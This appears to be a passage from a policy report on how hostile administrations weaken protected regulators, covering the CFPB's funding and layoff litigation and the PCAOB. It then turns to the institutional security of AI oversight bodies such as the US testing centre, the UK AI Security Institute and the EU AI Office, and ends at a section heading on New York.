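The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has its own income. Under Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" the amount the bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The appropriations committees may not review the transfers, so no subcommittee can do to the bureau what Fannie Mae's lobbyists wanted done to their regulator. The law also says the director does not need the White House budget office's consent for the bureau's financial plans. The Supreme Court upheld this funding arrangement in 2024 after a payday lenders' trade association challenged it as unconstitutional.

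Congress put one director in charge of the bureau, with a five-year term and protection from dismissal except for cause. Unlike a commission, a single director cannot deadlock or lack a quorum. But the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal in *Seila Law* (2020), which allowed Trump to dismiss Rohit Chopra, Biden's appointee, on February 1, 2025, although his term ran until autumn 2026.

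Dodd-Frank also requires the bureau to run a toll-free telephone number, a website and a database for complaints, and to appoint an ombudsman for people with private student loans. The bureau must have offices for fair lending, financial education, military families and older Americans, and a unit that researches consumer finance. A president can change many of the bureau's policies, but only Congress can repeal these requirements.

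### The stop-work order and the layoffs

Trump made Russell Vought acting director of the bureau on February 7, 2025. Vought already ran the White House budget office. The bureau did not need the budget director's consent for its financial plans, but as acting director Vought now made those plans himself. On February 8 he called the bureau "woke & weaponized" against "disfavored industries", and on February 10 he ordered employees to "stand down from performing any work task". Trump said that day that he wanted the bureau "totally eliminated".

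The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the staff, had sued the day before, along with the bureau's employee association, the NAACP, two consumer law groups and a pastor, Eva Steege. The government argued that a new administration was merely changing priorities. The bureau's chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, said under oath that the leadership was working to carry out its legal duties. He later conceded that the employees' contrary accounts were "not inaccurate" and that he had spoken of the agency's "closure". After hearing his cross-examination, Judge Amy Berman Jackson concluded that the officials had "absolutely no intention of operating the CFPB at all".

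Her injunction of March 28, 2025, barred mass layoffs and told the bureau to keep its contracts, data and complaints service. The legal fight over the layoffs has since gone back and forth:

| Date | Court | Effect on layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | Judge Jackson | Barred them |
| April 11, 2025 | Appeals panel | Allowed them where the bureau found, after a "particularized assessment", that its duties did not require the employee |
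| April 18, 2025 | Judge Jackson | Stopped a plan to dismiss nearly 90 percent of the staff |
| April 28, 2025 | Appeals panel | Restored the full bar |
| August 15, 2025 | Appeals panel, divided | Ruled for the administration |
| December 17, 2025 | Full appeals court | Threw out the August ruling and agreed to rehear the case |
| June 19, 2026 | Full appeals court | Kept the bar and asked Judge Jackson to consider a new plan |
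| July 10, 2026 | Judge Jackson | Paused the dispute and left the bar in place |

The bureau tried to dismiss nearly 90 percent of its staff less than a week after the panel allowed it to dismiss only employees it had assessed as unnecessary. The panel then withdrew the permission on its own initiative.

The administration adopted a smaller plan on March 31, 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the cut at about two-thirds of the workforce. Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) put it at around half of the remaining staff, with major losses in enforcement and supervision. On June 19, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026), the full D.C. Circuit refused to let the layoffs begin or to give Judge Jackson a 45-day deadline. The court has not yet decided how far a president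 may shrink an agency without Congress.

Meanwhile the administration found a way to reduce staff that the injunction did not clearly cover. In May 2026 the bureau announced that everyone would have to work in Washington. Employees elsewhere had until July 14 to accept, and Vought told them that declining would "result in your separation from the CFPB", according to Banking Dive. A lawyer's article in Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026), called this a "backhand reduction in force". It is harder for a court to judge whether an office move is really a layoff than to count layoff notices.

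### The lower cap

In July 2025, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, a 46 percent reduction, in the budget law that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had first proposed a cap of zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that this broke the rules for budget bills that can pass with a simple majority, and the committee then proposed 6.5 percent.

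This attack on the bureau was the hardest to contest, because Congress had set the cap and was entitled to lower it. Funding from outside the annual budget process protects an agency against a hostile subcommittee, but not against a majority in both chambers that has the president's support. The majority that lowered the cap still needed a public vote and had to settle for about half of what it wanted.

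### An agency head who would not ask

The bureau received no money from the Federal Reserve in the spring quarter of 2025 because Vought had chosen to spend the bureau's reserves first. On November 7, 2025, at Vought's request, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued an opinion on the words "combined earnings" in Dodd-Frank. Under that law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's combined earnings. Since 2022 the Federal Reserve had paid out more in interest than it took in, because it had raised interest rates to fight inflation.

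The two sides read the words differently:

- The bureau and the Federal Reserve had always taken combined earnings to mean income.
- The Office of Legal Counsel took it to mean income − interest paid.

If the Federal Reserve takes in $100 and pays out $110 in interest, it has $100 from which to fund the bureau under the first reading and a $10 loss under the second. The office concluded that under the second reading, the director had no duty to request any funds. Vought told the court on November 10 that the bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026. Ten days later he told Trump and Congress that no funds were legally available.

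On December 30, 2025, Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's reading of "earnings" in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*. Dictionaries give "something earned" as the word's main meaning, and Congress had written "net earnings" in another law about the Federal Reserve when it meant what remained after expenses. The government's formula also did not match the accounting definition of profit, because it subtracted interest but no other costs. It would have made the bureau's income depend on interest rates, so raising rates to fight inflation could have closed the bureau. Five former Federal Reserve officials added that the central bank does not track the figure the government wanted to use.

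The government's best argument was that financial professionals use "earnings" to mean profit, and Congress was writing a financial law. But the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, had told Congress in February 2025 that the law was "very clear" and that the payments had to continue in years when the Federal Reserve lost money, so Vought's bureau was refusing to ask for money that the Federal Reserve was willing to pay.

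The judge objected to the government's statement that funding might "lapse", because she considered the shortfall "the intended result of the defendants' own actions". In an October 2025 interview, Vought had said that the remaining staff were doing the duties required by law "while we close down the agency". The judge held that declining to request money would stop the work and so breach her injunction.

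Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million on January 9, 2026, while saying that he disagreed with her ruling. In March, Judge Edward Davila went further in a California case, ruling for three community groups. He held that the bureau's director has no authority to define the Federal Reserve's earnings and must keep requesting the money the bureau reasonably needs, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor).

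Judge Davila's order still leaves the amount to the director. Kaplinsky's *Vought Requests $75.8 Million for CFPB for 3rd Quarter of Fiscal Year* reports that Vought asked for $75.8 million for the spring quarter of 2026, compared with $104.2 million in the same quarter two years earlier. In a November 2025 letter, he estimated that the bureau needed about $280 million for the whole fiscal year, but a footnote put the cost of operating as the injunction required at $677 million. Judge Jackson noted that he had not explained the difference.

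The statute protects the bureau from a Congress that refuses to fund it and a budget office that might interfere, but not from a director who wants it to fail. The Federal Reserve must transfer money to the bureau, but the director first has to request an amount. Fannie Mae's current regulator faces less of this risk because the law requires its director to collect enough to cover the agency's reasonable costs, although a director can still dispute what is reasonable.

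Lack of money may now threaten the bureau less than it did. The administration had told the appeals court that the bureau would run out of money in the fourth quarter of 2026 at current staffing. In July the bureau's chief financial officer swore that it could keep its current staff indefinitely under the lower cap, as long as spending grew no faster than a government index of labour costs. He credited savings and the departure of employees. Those departures make it harder to argue that the bureau needs its old budget back.

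Vought's time as acting director ran out on August 1, 2026, under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Paoletta Becomes CFPB Acting Director* (2026)). Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in the first Trump administration. In July the union and the bureau agreed that Johnson should decide whether to pursue the layoffs. The pause lasts until 60 days after his confirmation. If the Senate has confirmed nobody by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell Judge Jackson whether the pause should continue. On September 17 the Senate Banking Committee voted 13–11, along party lines, to send Johnson's nomination to the full Senate (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)).

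### What the financial companies wanted

Some lenders tried to cut off the bureau's money, and payday lenders took their constitutional challenge to the Supreme Court. The dispute over "combined earnings" also began before Vought arrived. In October 2024 the bureau was defending the older reading against another lender, Purpose Financial, which had asked a court in South Carolina to dismiss the bureau's case. A year later the administration adopted much the same argument as Purpose Financial against its own agency. This is evidence that a regulated company supplied an idea, but not that it persuaded anyone in the White House to use it.

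Other companies had reasons to want the bureau weakened but not closed. When Vought announced that the money was running out, Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Funding Question Threatens to Upend Agenda* (2025) described the result as "more chaos" for the banks and financial technology firms that the bureau oversees. Writing and repealing rules both take staff, so a company that wants looser rules needs somebody at the bureau to draft them. Mortgage lenders also rely on the bureau's weekly table of average interest rates to work out which legal requirements apply to a loan.

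The choice of Johnson points the same way. He told the House in 2023 that the bureau was "ripe for reform" but also "capable of great good". The head of the Consumer Bankers Association praised his background in consumer protection, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*. At his hearing in July 2026 he said of eliminating the bureau, "That is not my intention" (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026)). Democrats object that he is too close to the industry. In February 2025 the bureau dropped a lawsuit that accused Capital One, his employer, of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. Capital One benefited, but nobody has shown that it caused the bureau to drop the case.

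The administration had its own reasons for the shutdown. Conservatives had opposed the bureau since its creation, and Vought told Congress in July 2026 that he had found it "weaponized" when he took over (Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026)). On the available evidence, the White House drove the campaign to close the bureau and went further than the large banks wanted. The shutdown as a whole therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Particular decisions, such as dropping a case, might yet meet it if a company's messages came to light. Installing a director whom the industry likes could also serve companies better than closure, because a future president would find it harder to call the appointment sabotage.

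### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

The bureau's director had already lost protection from removal when *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had protected members of regulatory boards. The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging the neglect or misconduct that the law required for dismissal.

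The majority extended the reasoning the Court had used against the CFPB in *Seila Law*. On that reasoning, the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who answers to voters for how officials use it, and he cannot fairly answer for an official he cannot dismiss. *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed an exception in 1935 because the justices then saw the Federal Trade Commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The modern commission investigates and sues companies, which is hard to distinguish from what the Justice Department does.

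Justice Elena Kagan had set out the opposing view in dissents from the Court's earlier steps, in 2020 and 2025. She argued that the Constitution contains no general rule about dismissing officials. Congress has the power to design agencies and has long used it to make some decisions, such as those about banks and markets, less exposed to the next election. On this view, the Court replaced elected legislators' choice with its own. Congress had also given these agencies wide powers on the understanding that they would be independent, and they keep those powers now that they have lost their independence.

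The Court had signalled its exception for the Federal Reserve in May 2025, in an order about two other boards. It called the central bank "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Kagan replied that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same legal foundation as that of other independent agencies. Her argument is the more logical one, since the Federal Reserve also supervises banks and writes rules that bind them. The exception may partly reflect fear of how markets would react if a president controlled interest rates. No agency created today could claim the same history, whatever the basis for the exception.

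*Trump v. Cook* concerned how far a surviving removal protection limits the president. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor "for cause" without defining the term. In August 2025 Trump said he was dismissing Lisa Cook because she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. Cook, who has stayed in office during the litigation, denied wrongdoing and argued that she had received no proper notice or chance to respond. If an untested accusation about a private matter were enough, a president could find cause to remove almost any governor, and the Federal Reserve's exemption would give them little protection.

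### What still binds a hostile administration

Even a president who can dismiss every agency head cannot lawfully order them to ignore a statute. But courts can enforce a statute more easily when it requires something specific. When the plaintiffs asked for an order that the bureau perform its duties, the bureau's lawyers objected that this was too vague to follow. Judge Jackson therefore wrote specific requirements, and she could copy those for the complaints line and the student loan ombudsman directly from Dodd-Frank. No law sets the number of companies the bureau must sue, and courts normally leave that choice to the agency.

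The bureau can therefore obey its statute and do very little. Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein (2026), three lawyers who follow it closely, observe in *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* that its leaders can limit it to the minimum the law requires "with or without a large budget and staff".

The law against withholding money that Congress has granted is hard to enforce. Under the Impoundment Control Act, a president who does not want to spend such money must ask Congress to cancel it. He may withhold it for 45 days of congressional session, then must release it unless Congress has agreed to the cancellation. In late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that most of it would expire before the 45 days were up. In September the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion, because the government had made a sufficient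 showing that the act bars suits like the one aid groups had brought. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may sue under the act, but has done so only once, in 1975.

The act was also a poor fit for the bureau because Vought was declining to collect money from the central bank, not withholding money already in the Treasury. The plaintiffs won by relying on Dodd-Frank and the existing injunction instead. The government used another spending law against them, the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. Attorney General Civiletti had applied it to the Federal Trade Commission in 1980. The bureau's lawyers argued that the central bank had no earnings, so drawing money from it would break this law. Judge Jackson answered that the Supreme Court had already accepted the bureau's funding as a valid appropriation.

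Layoff rules mostly delay dismissals. A federal agency that conducts a reduction in force must generally give 60 days' written notice and consider type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance when deciding whom to keep. These rules govern how an agency chooses people to dismiss but do little to limit how many it may dismiss. Employees who think the agency broke the rules usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can probably now dismiss as well.

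These legal protections depend on someone being able to sue. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A borrower who might someday need the bureau has a weak claim. A consumer group that uses its complaints database every week has a stronger one, as does an employee about to lose a job. But in August 2025 the appeals panel held that the employees' claims belonged in the civil-service system and that the other plaintiffs were not challenging a decision that a court could review. On that reasoning, an administration could dismantle an agency through hundreds of small steps without anyone being able to challenge the dismantling as a whole. The argument for the ruling is that judges are badly placed to run an agency and that elected officials should decide its size. The full court has thrown out the panel's ruling but has not yet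 issued its own.

The injunction has done more to preserve the bureau's ability to recover than to keep its work going. Many employees spent long periods on compulsory leave while the case went on. But the remaining staff and data would let a new director restart enforcement faster than Congress could build a new agency.

### The audit regulator: the same institution with a new board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how a protected regulator can be changed more quietly. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers rather than by Congress. The audit firms cannot choose another inspector. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members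 and approves its budget.

In May 2025 the House passed a version of the budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian found that this provision, like the proposal to cap the CFPB's funding at zero, did not belong in a budget bill. The final bill left it out, so the PCAOB kept its statute, its fees and its powers.

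Within three weeks of the bill becoming law, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then advertised all five seats. In January 2026 it appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the audit firm Ernst & Young, and three other new members. No court case comparable to the CFPB's followed. The Supreme Court had held in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss the PCAOB's members at will. The justices assumed then that SEC commissioners were protected from dismissal by the president. After *Slaughter* they probably are not, so the White House can now influence the PCAOB by dismissing commissioners, who can dismiss the board's members, in both cases without giving a reason.

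Replacing a board is also easier to defend than closing an agency. Elected governments are supposed to choose who leads their regulators, and the SEC is legally responsible for the PCAOB. Some critics of the old PCAOB thought it fined firms too heavily for minor faults. A new board that inspected just as thoroughly but fined less might be a reasonable correction. To judge whether the audit firms have gained anything, outsiders can look at the number and depth of inspections, which they can partly track through the PCAOB's published reports.

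### How often agencies die

Political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never closed, mainly because of Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 organisations that existed in a set of federal departments in 1923, or about 85 percent, still existed in 1973. He put the average death rate at 27.6 per 10,000 organisations a year, roughly half the failure rate of businesses.

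His method misses any agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and young agencies may be the most fragile. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis instead followed federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 from their start and found that 62 percent had ended by 1997. He traced much of the risk to political turnover, when an agency's opponents take power from the politicians who supported its creation.

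The two figures also measure different things. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving if he could trace it, even if it had changed its name or moved to another department. Lewis counted some thorough reorganisations as deaths, and his list included many small agencies that presidents or department heads had set up without a statute. An agency created by statute, like the CFPB, is probably less likely to be closed than the 62 percent figure suggests.

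In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis model politicians who are unsure how good a new agency is and learn from its failures. Those failures are rare, and budget pressure limits how long politicians can wait. The model implies that an agency's risk of termination first rises and then falls as it ages, and the postwar data broadly fit that pattern. An agency that survives its early years has given politicians evidence in its favour and has had time to gain defenders.

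The CFPB was 14 years old when Vought arrived, past the most dangerous period on this account, and it has survived. Its record so far also shows that such counts leave out whether an agency still does its work. If the bureau had kept its name, its telephone line and a skeleton staff but never brought another case, Kaufman and Lewis would both have counted it as surviving.

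## Who controls the money, staff and existence of AI oversight bodies

The US government's main AI testing centre is a small unit of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could sue their acting director because Congress had written the bureau's duties into law. CAISSI has no statute of its own, so its employees would have almost nothing to ask a judge to enforce.

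Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work, also without a statute, but on a much larger budget. The European Union's AI Office enforces a law against the companies that make general-purpose AI models. New York is setting up an office that the largest AI developers will pay for, and California assigned its 2025 law on advanced AI to two existing offices.

| Body | Legal authority | Money | Staff | Who chooses the leader | Information |
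|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No statute, no power over companies | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Small, with departures in 2026 | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | Voluntary agreements |
| AISI (UK) | No statute, no regulatory powers | About $80–90 million a year, as American comparisons from 2026 imply | More than three times CAISSI's | The government | Voluntary agreements |
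| AI Office (EU) | AI Act of 2024, with fines | Part of the Commission's budget, in euros | More than 140 planned in 2024 | European Commission | Can demand documents and test models |
| New York's office | State law in force from January 1, 2027 | Its full costs, in US dollars, shared among large developers | New office | Superintendent of financial services | Compulsory reports |
| California | State law of 2025 | The two offices' ordinary state budgets | No dedicated body | Voters elect the attorney general; the governor appoints the emergency director | Compulsory incident reports |

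### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, and put it inside its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but he kept the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The administration also told it to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. The centre survived the change of administration because the new one found uses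 for it, and no law would have stopped Trump from closing it.

The centre's money is a small part of a large appropriation. A letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations lists $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million is for the centre. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which suggests a ceiling rather than a guaranteed amount. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, which gives it about $15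 million a year. After that it depends on one line in an annual spending bill, as Fannie Mae's regulator did.

The centre depends on AI companies for information about their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results. Signing is voluntary, and neither companies nor federal agencies have to act on the centre's findings.

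### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department told Mitchell that Fall would bring "scientific leadership". Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, and that some people attributed this to hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

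A director who had just left one developer would have been judging that company's models and its rivals', which is a legitimate reason to choose someone else. The department did not give that reason in its statement.

Fall resigned in July. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports a department official's explanation that the appointment had been interim from the start. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without calling the appointment temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

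The Senate does not confirm the centre's director, and no law sets a term or limits the reasons for dismissal. The director therefore had no protection to lose when *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection from dismissal for members of regulatory boards. The administration could remove the director of a technical body in four days without having to give a reason.

### The June 2026 executive order

In the spring of 2026, powerful new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, persuaded parts of the administration that it needed to see such models before the public did. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, recounts that Trump was due to sign an order on May 21. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had raised concerns. An earlier draft had reportedly given the government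 90 days to review a model. The order that Trump signed on June 2, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 and works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
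2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

The order rules out compulsory licensing. It requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but does not mention the centre. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do the centre's existing work. The order relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service, which notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested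 2027 funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it had to set up.

The administration had a good reason to involve the NSA, which has long experience of cyberattacks and can handle classified results. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, praised the agency's expertise in a letter to the White House on June 26, but complained about a second decision that month.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the administration carried out the order. They worried that people could use advanced models to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings and American companies use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

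The ban was partial. In July the centre, then called CAISI, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it judged probably the most capable available for download (CAISI, 2026). Later that month it and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Both assessments covered skill at cyberattacks, so the danger of describing such skills in public cannot fully explain why the centre had to stop publishing about other models.

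Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13, citing press reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had asked for them to be covered in its own plan. Khanna also asked why the department had removed information about its testing agreements with technology companies. In May, it had taken down a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

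Stopping publication matters more for this centre than for most agencies. A bank supervisor that publishes nothing can still order a bank to stop making risky loans, but the centre cannot give companies orders. Its influence outside government comes almost entirely from what customers, legislators and other researchers learn from its reports.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Less than two weeks after the order promised a voluntary system, the Commerce Department required Anthropic, on national security grounds, to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic took the models offline, and the department let them return at the start of July. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticises the administration, called the ban chaotic in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity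 Policy* (2026).

The department was using its export powers, which are unrelated to the testing centre. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that these findings had little effect. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who was not usually involved in AI policy, had been receptive to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial system.

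The two sides disagree about how it came to this. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes much of the breakdown to personal clashes. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources with a stake in the outcome, but in none of them did the centre's technical judgement decide the matter.

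AI companies do not appear to have wanted the centre weakened. OpenAI had called on policymakers to strengthen and fund it. A former Anthropic employee ceased to be the centre's director, and Anthropic then lost access to its foreign customers. Sacks, a technology investor, reportedly helped to weaken the June order, but that is not evidence that a developer asked him to. The record so far shows that White House officials gained power over the centre through its leadership and its ability to publish, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

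### Staff who report to the White House

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Like the testing centre, the force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

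The same month, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes these details to The Information, a news site. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former government officials who said that by November 8 the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

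Critics quoted there fear that the White House could politicise the centre's findings or soften them to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support part of the second view, because the centre's distance from the White House had left it with little say over Anthropic's models.

But an adviser's influence lasts only while the president and his staff want the advice. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Under the new arrangement, he will both supervise the people who test a model and help decide what the public learns about it. Without published reports from the centre to compare with the White House's decisions, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had changed the testers' conclusions.

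### A bill to write the centre into law

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill that would establish the centre in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. That is twice the 2026 appropriation, but only a third more than the centre has with the loan. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to authorise $100 million a year and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both.

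According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill's sponsors from authorising more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

If Congress passes the bill, a president will no longer be able to close the centre without a new law, and the centre could promise recruits a more secure job. But it would still need an appropriation every year, and the White House could still replace the director or leave the post empty. Developers would still be free to refuse the centre access, because the bill mostly makes permanent what the centre already does. Judge Jackson's orders to the consumer bureau relied on specific duties, such as running a complaints line, so how well the bill protects the centre in court would depend on how precisely it describes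 the centre's work.

The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either join another Commerce Department office or become a separate one within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing products for danger. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict between leasing and safety. A military or diplomatic department would bring other pressures, and the June order shows that security officials tend to keep results secret.

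### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that planned legislation would make it an arm's-length public body, but Parliament has not passed such a law. A future government could therefore shrink or close the institute by an administrative decision, just as an American president could close CAISSI.

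Its position is stronger in practice, starting with money. ABC News reports that CAISSI gets about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, while Transformer says that the institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding. The comparisons seem far apart because they start from different American figures:

- One-eighth, measured against the $10 million appropriation, implies a British budget of about $80 million.
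- Almost six times, measured against the $15 million that includes the loan, implies just under $90 million.

The two estimates of the British budget are therefore close, and most of the apparent difference comes from the American loan. Both convert a budget set in pounds into dollars, so exchange rates also affect them.

The institute also has more than three times CAISSI's staff and better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to other regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISSI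 found.

This is the best available evidence that closeness to the head of government helps a testing body. UK AISI has also kept publishing, and in July 2026 it released results on how well downloadable models carry out cyberattacks, the kind of information that had worried American officials. But its influence has come from ministers who value it, and its work depends on companies agreeing to be tested. Neither gives it legal protection, and the institute has not yet had to work under a government that wanted to close it.

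### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up by a decision of January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The AI Act, adopted later that year, makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and assigns that work to the office. The office can demand documents from a developer, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

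Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore cannot withhold information from the office simply by declining to sign an agreement.

The office is not independent of the Commission, however. It has no board or legal identity of its own, and the Commission funds it, appoints its director and can reorganise it. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff in five units. One unit deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance, while others promote research, innovation and socially useful AI. The same management is therefore responsible for both promoting European AI and regulating it.

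The AI Act still limits what a hostile Commission could do. If the Commission closed the office, it would still have to enforce the rules, and only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, could repeal that duty. The Commission could more easily enforce the rules slowly, because the act leaves it a good deal of choice about when to open a case and how large a fine to impose.

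### New York: an office paid for by AI developers

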